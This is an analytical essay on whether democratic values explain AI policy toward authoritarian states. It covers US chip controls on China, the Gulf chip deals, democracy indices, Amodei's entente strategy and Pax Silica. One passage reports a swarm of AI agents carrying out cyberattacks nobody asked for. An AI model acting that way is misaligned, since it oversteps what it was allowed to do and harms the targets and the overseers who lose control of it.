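# Democratic Values as a Justification for AI Policy Toward Authoritarian States

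## What does it mean to treat countries differently in AI policy because of their values?

Governments, AI companies and researchers often argue that democracies should lead in artificial intelligence, and that states without free elections should get fewer chips, no access to the best models, or no seat where countries negotiate the rules. China is the usual target. It is the most powerful authoritarian state, its AI laboratories trail the best American ones by months, and the United States has restricted its purchases of AI chips since 2022. The argument appeals to values, but it is harder to tell whether values explain actual decisions about who gets what, including two that the US government made in November 2025.

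In early November 2025, Reuters relayed a report that the White House would not let Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sell its B30A chip to China (*US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China*, 2025). Several Chinese customers already had samples. *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*, published by The Decoder, described the B30A as a toned-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell design, but large clusters of B30As can train the kind of model behind modern chatbots. Within two weeks, on 19 November, the US government allowed G42 and Humain, companies in the Gulf monarchies of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of the more powerful Blackwell chips each (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025).

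China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are not democracies, and *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places all three in its lowest category. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US Commerce Department justified the exports by citing American "AI dominance", technological leadership and recent partnership agreements. It required both companies to meet security and reporting requirements but did not mention elections or rights. In July 2026 the department went further and let the UAE government and approved companies obtain advanced chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the department cited the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. The United States also allowed some chip exports to China. *House panel details 879,868 approved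 Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (Inquisitr, 2026) describes records of licences for 879,868 older chips, about a quarter of the number that companies had requested.

Values may still play a part. One can argue that authoritarian rule makes a state dangerous in proportion to its power, and that China is the only authoritarian state with the laboratories, economy and army to matter. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes roughly this argument. The company, which makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese laboratories, says it concentrates on the Chinese Communist Party because no other regime is as able to use AI to entrench authoritarian rule. On this view, a sale to Abu Dhabi carries less risk than one to Beijing, though neither government answers to voters. But lower risk alone is not a reason to sell. The reasons US officials openly gave were American leadership in AI, partnership with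 the Gulf states, help against Iran, and trade and investment. The US probably had mixed motives: values may help to explain why it refused sales to Beijing, and interests explain why it approved sales to Abu Dhabi.

### How V-Dem and Freedom House grade countries

A state is democratic if its people can remove their rulers through free and fair elections, and authoritarian if they cannot. Democracy requires that parties can form and compete, that nearly all adults can vote, and that journalists and critics can speak freely between elections. A liberal democracy also protects individual rights and has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. A country can be democratic without being liberal, for instance if voters freely choose a government that then ignores court rulings.

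Most grading of countries on democracy relies on two indices. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, who rate about 600 political attributes. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines an electoral part (clean elections, free expression, free association) with a liberal part (checks on the executive, civil liberties, the rule of law). V-Dem calls authoritarian states "autocracies", and its related Regimes of the World scheme sorts countries into four categories. Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive. Electoral autocracies hold them, but the elections are not sufficiently free or fair. Electoral democracies hold sufficiently free and fair elections, and liberal democracies also have checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law.

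In *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), Freedom House, an American non-governmental organisation, gives each country 0 to 4 points on 25 indicators, with up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. The two totals, weighted equally, determine whether the country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free. According to the Global Democracy Coalition's summary of the report, outside analysts propose the scores, regional specialists vet them, and the published figure is a consensus. The score measures the freedom that people actually enjoy, so both governments and insurgent armies can lower it. China scores 9 out of 100, India 62 and the United States 81.

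Both sets of figures describe the end of 2025:

| Source | Category | Countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord and colleagues (V-Dem) | Liberal democracy | 31 | 7% |
| | Electoral democracy | 56 | 19% |
| | Electoral autocracy | 57 | 46% |
| | Closed autocracy | 35 | 28% |
| Freedom House | Free | 88 | 21% |
| | Partly Free | 48 | 39% |
| | Not Free | 59 | 40% |

V-Dem classes 74% of people as living under authoritarian governments, while Freedom House puts only 40% in countries it rates Not Free. Much of the gap comes from India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population. V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy, and Freedom House rates it Partly Free. India's classification also affects the historical trend. Our World in Data, which charts V-Dem's figures, reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2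 billion in 2025, and India's reclassification accounts for 1.4 billion of that drop. For 21 countries, V-Dem's margin of error straddles the line between democracy and autocracy. Its best estimate is 87 democracies, but the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

The indices still have some use, since they agree about China and Norway. But a policy that sorts countries by form of government needs a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off greatly affects who is included. A club of liberal democracies would cover 7% of the world's people and exclude the United States, which V-Dem downgraded to an electoral democracy in its latest report. A club of all democracies would cover about a quarter. A club that excluded only Not Free countries would cover 60%.

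### Why chips are the usual point of control

The stakes in this debate come from a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the economy, science and the balance of power about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Anthropic describes it as a "country of geniuses in a data center" and expects it by 2028. If that is roughly right, a lead of a year or two could matter far more than a similar lead in car-making, particularly if AI systems help to build their successors.

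Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. For more than a decade, models have improved as developers used more compute, and every answer a trained model gives a customer also takes computing time. Better algorithms help, but researchers find them by running experiments, which also need chips. Talent and data matter too, but they are much harder to stop at a border than chips, which are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, sell and ship. Engineers can emigrate, and researchers can publish their methods.

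The companies that design and make the most advanced chips, and those that build the chip-making machines, are mostly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A few governments can therefore restrict the machines as well as the chips. In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced that it had approved a bill to tighten limits on chip-making tools. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that without these tools China could not make its own advanced chips, probably for years. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese producer, would produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

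The control has gaps, though, because a company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent time on one in a third country. The US government moved to restrict this only in November 2026, as CBS News reported in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Chinese laboratories have also stayed close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes to talent, loopholes of this kind and distillation, which means collecting a rival model's answers in bulk and training one's own model on them. Advocates of controls see this as a reason to close the loopholes, though sceptics may take it as a sign that restricting chips is less effective than it looks.

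### Four things a policy can withhold

Much of the debate fails to distinguish between measures that have little in common except their target. A government or company can withhold inputs (chips and the tools to make them), access to models, the products of AI such as medicines and economic growth, or a say in the rules. A reason for withholding one of these may not justify withholding another.

The usual worry about selling AI inputs such as chips to an authoritarian state is that chips are general-purpose and the seller largely loses control of them on delivery. The same cluster can search for new antibiotics and sift intercepted messages. This worry is serious, and it applies to the whole country because the government can pressure any company within its reach.

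This applies only partly to models. A developer that serves a model over the internet keeps the model on its own machines, so it can refuse requests to write malware and still answer a chemistry teacher in Chengdu. Distillation complicates this, since even innocent-looking answers can help train a rival. So does capability, since Anthropic points out that its Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws and chain them into an attack without human help. Both concerns favour screening users and holding back the most dangerous systems, but they don't obviously favour cutting off a billion people. The case changes if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then copy them and strip out the safeguards.

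Products made with AI's help are even further removed from surveillance. A cancer drug that an AI system helped discover can't be used to monitor anyone. Economic growth from AI is a harder case, because a richer state can pay for more police and missiles, so the military concern remains. But the same reasoning would count against most ordinary trade with authoritarian states, and someone who accepts that trade needs to explain why growth from AI is different.

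Giving a government a say in the rules does not give it computing power, so the worry about misused chips does not apply. Any objection has to concern how the government would use its vote. Diya (2024), in *How Authoritarian Value Systems Undermine Global AI Governance*, gives the example of Chinese and Russian delegations proposing UN resolutions on "information security" that were worded broadly enough to cover control over information itself. That is a good reason to be wary of their drafts on speech and surveillance, but a much weaker reason to leave them out of an agreement on, for example, AI-assisted biological weapons, which would be meant to bind the states that worry everyone else.

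Some advocates of controls already make these distinctions. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chips for China but also supports talks on AI safety with Chinese experts. *Agile Alliances*, a report by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, recommended Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands as partners for hardware controls, and Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia, Singapore and Japan for writing norms. Singapore is on both lists, although V-Dem now classifies it as an electoral autocracy.

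Policies adopted for different reasons can have the same effects. If export controls leave a Chinese laboratory short of chips, a Shanghai hospital that relies on its model gets a worse one, whatever officials intended. Someone who defends chip controls on military grounds therefore still needs to address the lost medicines and growth. They might argue that the danger outweighs the loss, or that democracies should make up for it by sharing AI products while withholding the inputs used to make them.

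### Three roles that democratic values can play

"Democratic values" here means elected and accountable government, individual rights, the rule of law and free expression. People on the same side of the debate use the phrase for quite different purposes.

Sometimes a policy treats countries differently in order to promote certain values. CSET, for example, asks how the United States and its allies can steer AI to promote liberal democratic values and resist authoritarian uses of it. A policy with that goal should be judged by its results. If a restriction does not reduce censorship in China and sends poorer countries to Chinese suppliers, it has failed, even if the target deserved to be restricted. The second outcome is plausible, since Diya observes that countries that find Western technology too expensive already turn to China and Saudi Arabia for affordable infrastructure.

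Other arguments use a state's form of government to predict what it will do. Anthropic argues, for example, that dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, that these people can refuse, and that AI may remove the need for them. Such predictions are empirical claims, so they can be tested against evidence, and they need to specify the behaviour in question. A government that jails its critics may or may not be more likely to invade a neighbour, and neither behaviour tells us much about how carefully its companies test their models. (Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, but that could reflect commercial pressure or weak regulation as easily as one-party rule.) A predictor also matters less once better information is available, just as an insurer cares less about a driver's age after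 seeing twenty years of clean driving. The security conditions on G42 and Humain fit this pattern, because the Commerce Department proposed to monitor what the two companies did with the chips rather than treat the character of their governments as decisive.

Treating countries differently because of their values can also mean treating democracy as a qualification for holding power. When Anthropic writes that responsibility for shaping AI's rules "should rest with democratically elected governments", the claim is partly about who has the standing to decide. Even a kind and competent dictator lacks that standing, because the people he rules never had a choice. This argument bears most directly on who writes the rules and who controls the strongest systems, and hardly at all on who may buy a medicine. It also has to be applied more consistently than the predictive argument, because if the lack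 of elections disqualifies China's government, it also disqualifies those of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, however small their armies are.

Diya disputes the assumption behind all of these uses, that a country's values follow from its form of government. She treats authoritarianism as a set of values found in democracies too, and cites COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. An investigation found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white ones. Laws made by democracies can also become templates for censorship abroad, as a German law on removing illegal content from social media did in 13 countries, by one think tank's count. Diya also doubts that authoritarian governments can be trusted to regulate AI in the public interest. She would require every government, elected or not, to make its rules through a transparent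 and accountable process.

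## What is the argument that democracies should lead in AI?

The basic argument is that AI will soon change how states control their citizens and which states can coerce others, and that authoritarian governments would use this power badly. On this view, democracies make the best models and control most of the chip supply, so they should stay ahead, keep their rivals from catching up, and use their lead to set the terms on which everyone else gets AI. Think tanks, officials and AI companies have made versions of this case since about 2020. They disagree about how large the lead must be, what to offer the states left behind, and what to ask of them in return.

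### From allied cooperation to a race

The early versions of the argument came from Washington and were mostly about the AI of the time. CSET's *Agile Alliances*, published in February 2020, urged the United States and its allies to defend against governments that use technology to watch and censor people, pool resources with like-minded countries, and project influence by promoting AI that respects human rights. A year later, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, issued its final report, which focused more on military and technological rivalry with China. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead in chip-making and to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep the best chip-making machines out of China. It also asked for stronger protection of privacy and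 civil liberties when American agencies use AI.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the policy, describes how in 2021 and 2022 a general worry about misuse of advanced AI turned into a worry about China in particular. China looked able both to misuse AI and to gain a strategic advantage by reaching human-level AI first. The commission's report suggests that this shift was well under way by early 2021.

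In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much more dramatic forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays with a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by about the end of the decade, and thought it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. His example was the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with perhaps two or three decades' lead in technology destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost few soldiers. He argued that if AI could do decades of research in a few years, a lead of a year or two could have the same effect.

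Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to have a lead for safety reasons. A country two years ahead of its rival has time to stop and fix a dangerous system, which a country in a close race does not. Once the United States was clearly winning, he would have it offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in China's internal affairs.

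A month later, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between a democratic vision of AI and an authoritarian one, and that there was no third option. He asked for better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international arrangements for setting norms. He wanted poorer countries to have a role in those arrangements and talks with China to continue.

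In December 2024, Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny published *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, which makes a more defensive argument. It starts from what a hostile state or group could do with advanced AI, and concludes that the US government must learn what the best models can do and plan a defence with its allies. In this argument, a lead matters largely because it is hard for a government to prepare for a weapon it has never seen.

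These texts come from overlapping groups of people, so they are not fully independent of one another. Schmidt and Matheny both sat on the commission, and Matheny was CSET's founding director before he led RAND, a research institute that advises the US government. Tarun Chhabra (2025), a co-author of *Agile Alliances*, later argued for chip controls before the Senate on Anthropic's behalf.

### The entente strategy

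Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good AI could do. He expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace. It can help whoever uses it, and surveillance and propaganda are already major tools of authoritarian rule. He adds that American policymakers once believed trade would liberalise China, and it didn't. He therefore thinks democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to protect themselves and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries.

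Amodei calls his plan an "entente strategy", a name he credits to a forthcoming RAND paper. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Tegmark thinks it would harm American security. The plan has four steps:

1. Secure the supply chain. A coalition of democracies expands its own AI quickly and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. Even a temporary advantage would do at this stage.
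2. Gain military superiority. The coalition uses its better AI to become much stronger than its adversaries. This is the stick.
3. Offer the benefits. The coalition shares what AI produces with a wider and wider group of countries, in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy. This is the carrot. Amodei compares it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.
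4. Isolate the rest. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries eventually do better by taking the same bargain. They give up competing with democracies, receive all the benefits and avoid a fight with a superior opponent.

The steps depend on one another. The carrot attracts countries only if they can't get something similar from China, so the chip restrictions come first. Isolation works only if most of the world accepts the carrot. The stick is for governments that would rather go without new medicines than change their policies.

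If the plan worked, Amodei says, the result could be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, and many people believed, as the political scientist Francis Fukuyama did, that liberal democracy had won for good. Amodei hopes that democracies could make their lead in AI last. He says this would be very difficult and would require close cooperation between AI companies and governments, as well as "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to offer incentives and when to apply pressure.

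The plan also has a domestic part. Amodei thinks that with the best AI, democracies could counter foreign propaganda and provide channels of information that authoritarian governments lack the skill to block. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, one of the activists who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He also believes that better health and education make people less inclined to support authoritarian leaders.

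*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a January 2025 commentary, credits Amodei with two new ideas: using AI's benefits to persuade authoritarian states to stop competing, and then using AI to defeat their censorship. Aschenbrenner had proposed something like the first idea four months before Amodei did. But he would not have interfered in China's domestic affairs, whereas Amodei's coalition would promote democracy and try to get past the censors. A Chinese government that cared mainly about staying in power might accept Aschenbrenner's terms but refuse Amodei's.

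### Are AI's benefits a bargaining chip?

The entente strategy uses the benefits of AI to win support, which is hard to reconcile with other parts of *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei suggests there that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Near the end, he says it is easy to argue that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and easy from there to argue that "everyone's children deserve that right equally", which presumably includes children whose governments refuse to support the entente.

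The tension became sharper in January 2025, after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to the performance of the best American models at lower cost. Some people took this as a sign that export controls had failed. Amodei (2025) disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that if China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might take a lead and keep it. He wrote that the aim was to stop authoritarian states from gaining military dominance, not to deny them the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life, which everyone should be able to have.

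One way to reconcile the two essays is to withhold chips and share medicines. A government that will get the medicines anyway then has less reason to support the coalition. The coalition could still bargain with chips, access to models, military protection and some kinds of economic help, so the strategy would survive in a narrower form. But this differs somewhat from what Amodei described in October 2024, when adversaries had to stop competing in order to receive "all the benefits".

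In September 2025, according to Chhabra, Anthropic extended its ban on users in places such as China to companies anywhere whose majority owners have their headquarters there. The ban depends on who owns a company rather than on what it does, so it would cover a Chinese-owned drug developer in Switzerland as well as a maker of surveillance cameras.

### How the argument changed in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he names four tools that could help a government seize or keep power: swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance of nearly all communication, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". He thinks all four tend to favour authoritarian rule, although democracies have legitimate uses for some of them.

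He then ranks the actors who worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it combines strong AI, authoritarian rule and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI come second, because AI tools need few people to run them and could bypass the safeguards that stop a government from turning its army or intelligence services on its own citizens. Authoritarian states that host large data centres but don't build frontier models come third, and AI companies come last.

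Amodei also answers the objections that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror and that defences would improve along with attacks. He argues that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, or that a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment at which to retaliate. He expects defences to improve, but only for a country whose AI is about as good as the attacker's, and the leader may pull away if each generation of AI helps to build the next. Even in a stable balance, several equally strong powers could each use AI to repress their own populations, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Amodei therefore considers AI-enabled repression a reason to act even without an invasion.

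He concludes that democracies should not sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, and compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He argues that democracies should arm themselves with AI and that their intelligence services should use it to weaken authoritarian governments from within, but he would completely rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He also raises the more radical possibility that authoritarian rule will become unacceptable in the age of AI, just as feudalism became unworkable after the Industrial Revolution.

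In May 2026, Anthropic said it wanted democracies to have a 12-to-24-month lead over China in AI by 2028. In its hopeful scenario, American laboratories release much stronger models in 2028 and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules and norms. In the other scenario, Chinese laboratories stay only a few months behind by using smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation, while Huawei and Alibaba win over poorer countries with cheap systems that are good enough.

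Anthropic gives several reasons for wanting such a large lead. A government with better AI could field new military capabilities within weeks. A close race would also push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, and make governments reluctant to regulate, which is close to Aschenbrenner's point about the safety margin. Anthropic adds that talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It also expects a lead to reinforce itself, because better technology attracts partners, mostly through commercial incentives, and partners enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the norms.

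Amodei proposed the coalition again in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Members would share chips, intelligence and AI-powered defences, and deny chips to adversaries. They would also spread AI's economic benefits faster among themselves, for example by approving each other's drugs more easily. Amodei hopes that coordination would help developing countries too.

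The terms of entry are looser than in 2024. Democracies would start the coalition, but "less naturally aligned" states could join if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression and adopting safeguards for civil liberties. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. This is still conditionality, meaning that a benefit depends on a government's form or behaviour, but the emphasis has shifted somewhat from form towards behaviour, though it isn't clear how far. A one-party state could promise not to use AI for mass surveillance, but Amodei also wants courts or legislatures to be able to check the government's use of autonomous weapons, which such a state might find much harder to accept.

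In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, treats this as a change of course, because in January Amodei had thought it impossible to slow AI when authoritarian states would carry on. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he changed his mind because AI was increasingly building its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

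Amodei still argued for a democratic lead after this change. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*), and he would slow down only by as much as the American lead allows. In November, he again rejected a pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He wanted the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety, so his plan now needs the agreement of the country it aims to hold back.

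### The argument in six premises

The argument can be reconstructed as six premises, though none of these authors lists them all. Each premise has a stronger and a weaker form.

1. Authoritarian states will use AI to repress their own people. The strong form says that AI will make repression far worse and perhaps permanent. The weak form says only that these governments will add AI to the tools they already use.
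2. They will use AI to dominate other countries. This can mean conquest or, more weakly, greater power to threaten, spy and interfere.
3. Democracies can be trusted with a lead. They must avoid abusing it, at home or abroad, and must also keep control of the systems they build. In the weak form they are merely safer than the alternative, provided that the law restrains them.
4. Exclusion secures that lead at an acceptable cost. Strongly put, it keeps democracies well ahead for the years that matter. More modestly, it delays the rival somewhat. Either way the delay has to be worth the lost trade and the hostility that exclusion may provoke.
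5. Exclusion does not wrong the people it shuts out. The weak form covers chips and other inputs with military uses. The strong form also covers medicines and growth, which a coalition would hold back until a government changed its policies.
6. Democracies are entitled to set the rules. They might set them only for themselves and those who choose to join, or for everyone.

The first two premises describe a danger, and the third is that a democratic lead would be safer. The fourth and fifth are about the means. Together these five support denying a rival the chips it needs to catch up, though someone worried only about war can leave out the claim about repression. The sixth premise is needed to show that the leading countries may write rules for everybody else, since a country can be ahead without having any right to decide for others.

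The table gives one reading of which premises each text needs:

| Text | Needs in the strong form | Needs only weakly, or hardly at all |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 1, 3, 6 | 2, 4, 5 |
| National Security Commission on AI | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5, 6 |
| Aschenbrenner | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5, 6 |
| Altman | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4, 5 |
| Zelikow and colleagues | 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Amodei, October 2024 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | none |
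| Amodei, January 2025 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5, 6 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 3, 5 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5 |
| Amodei, June 2026 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3, 6 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |

The argument from Zelikow and his co-authors assumes the least, because a government should prepare for hostile AI even if it doubts that export controls work or that democracies deserve to be in charge. Aschenbrenner's argument assumes much more about power, but little about who has the right to lead. He expects the United States to dictate terms because it will have won, and his offer of non-interference implies that he could accept repression inside China. His argument does require trust in the winner, which he bases on the checks and balances of the American constitution.

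Altman, by contrast, cares most about whose values shape AI, so his article relies heavily on the claim that democracies should set the norms, though he would give other countries a part in writing them.

The argument in Amodei's October 2024 essay depends on the strong form of all six premises because the entente strategy is the most far-reaching: it arms the coalition, withholds benefits from countries that don't support it, and aims to change how other countries are governed. His later essays rely on weaker premises in places. The DeepSeek essay drops the strong form of the fifth premise, since it says that people in authoritarian countries should share in the scientific and medical benefits. The June 2026 coalition relies on that strong form again to the extent that non-members are actually denied those benefits.

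Amodei has become more cautious about whom to trust with AI. By January 2026 democracies were second on his list of dangers, and in June he wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. Anthropic's May 2026 paper shows more trust in elected governments, because its hopeful scenario depends on them using a lead of a year or two well.

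## Where have governments and companies sorted countries by their form of government?

Official documents on AI have praised democratic values since 2019, but hardly any rule on who may buy chips or use models depends on whether a government is elected. Most depend instead on arms embargoes, smuggling, company ownership or, in one case, citizenship. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 came closest to listing favoured democracies, but the United States withdrew it before companies had to comply.

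### Declarations of shared values

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Under these principles, everyone who builds or runs AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. All 36 members endorsed them, as did six other countries. A month later the G20, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, adopted the same passage, with its reference to democratic values. Egypt, which Nord and colleagues class as an electoral autocracy, has since endorsed the OECD version. The principles, updated in 2024, are not binding and give nobody access to anything, so an authoritarian government gives up very little by endorsing them.

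Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 to support research and practical projects. Their founding statement committed them to AI consistent with human rights, fundamental freedoms and "our shared democratic values". The founders included Singapore and India, which V-Dem now classes as electoral autocracies. The partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024.

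The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021, at President Biden's first Summit for Democracy, to stop authoritarian governments from misusing technology. In March 2023 the United States and 24 other governments endorsed a voluntary code of conduct, promising to consider human rights when deciding whether to export goods, software or technology that could enable serious abuses.

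The launch was about authoritarian governments, but the code addresses what a buyer might do with a particular product. An official who followed it could refuse a spyware sale to an elected government and still approve hospital software for an unelected one. Each government applies the code to its own exports and faces no penalty for ignoring it.

### The chip controls on China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making tools to China. It argued that China used such technology to build advanced weapons, make faster and more accurate military decisions, and commit human rights abuses. Most of the announcement concerned the military, but repression was an official reason from the start. The department did not cite China's lack of elections, and it did not impose the same limits on Vietnam, another one-party state.

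A year later, the United States extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, largely because chips sold there might end up in China. The requirement also covered companies headquartered in China or another state under a US arms embargo, wherever they operated. These rules rely on the country groups in American export law, which are based on arms embargoes and worries about the spread of weapons rather than on form of government, although many of the states in the strictest groups are authoritarian.

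US policy on chips for China has since changed several times, although China's form of government has not. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. It reversed this in July, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December, a month after the refusal over the B30A, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is much stronger than the H20, if the US government received 25%. He promised to protect national security, create American jobs and keep the American lead in AI. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

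The main controls are still in place in December 2026, despite the licences for older chips. China's form of government can't explain why the same administration tightened them in April 2025 and loosened them that July. Revenue, jobs and the wish to keep Chinese customers on American chips are more likely explanations.

### The Diffusion Framework and the Gulf deals

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework a week before it left office. It sorted the whole world into three groups:

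- The United States placed almost no limits on chip sales to 18 favoured partners.
- It continued to refuse advanced chips to Macau and about two dozen states under arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- Everyone else got a quota. By default, a country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027, measured in Nvidia H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double that, and a company that passed a security review could import up to 320,000 over two years. Small orders, of up to about 1,700 chips, did not count.

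The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. The White House said in its fact sheet that the 18 partners had robust systems for protecting technology and that their technology sectors were aligned with American security and foreign policy. It also warned that AI could help hostile states build weapons, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance. Elections were not a criterion, and Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel had the same default quota as Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

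The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before most of its requirements were to take effect. The Commerce Department argued that the framework would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The department did not argue that the framework had misjudged which countries were democratic.

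The administration turned to deals with individual governments. On the day of the withdrawal, Trump was in Saudi Arabia at the start of a Gulf tour. During the tour, the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The licences that G42 and Humain received that November allowed far fewer. But by the framework's measure of processing power, a Blackwell chip counts for more than two H100s, so G42's allowance of 35,000 would have exceeded the default quota for the entire UAE. In July 2026 the United States dropped the licence requirement for approved Emirati buyers.

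### Pax Silica

Pax Silica was the main American-led coalition on AI in December 2026. It began a year earlier as a non-binding agreement on supply chains for chips, minerals, energy and AI models. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. Ang (2025), in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, described the partners as close US allies.

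In the official Australian text of *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), the signatories promise to try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. They want suppliers that are "committed to fair market practices", and they agree to act against dumping and overcapacity, which are common complaints about Chinese industry. The declaration does not mention democracy, elections or human rights.

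NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* carries a more pointed version. It credits Trump with the idea, mentions "state-backed" overcapacity and calls for data centres and networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The Australian text has none of these phrases. Neither version mentions democracy, though the NE Global one mentions free enterprise. Evidently, the NE Global version can treat a country as one of concern, and both versions can treat one as a trusted partner, without considering how its government came to power.

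The coalition grew quickly. Qatar, the UAE and India joined in January and February 2026, and several European countries and the Philippines followed in the spring. In June the State Department announced ten more, as reported in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Nearly three dozen countries also signed a separate declaration under the initiative, in which they committed themselves to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI. After Italy joined in July, Pax Silica had 26 member countries, plus the European Union. (The Netherlands is usually counted as a member, although it has not signed.)

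The value of membership is less clear. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the coalition a reversal of the Diffusion Framework because it offers technology to partners and so far has no licensing requirements. Members may hope for investment, such as a planned chip factory in Israel or a 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines. But membership does not entitle a country to chips and is not required to buy them.

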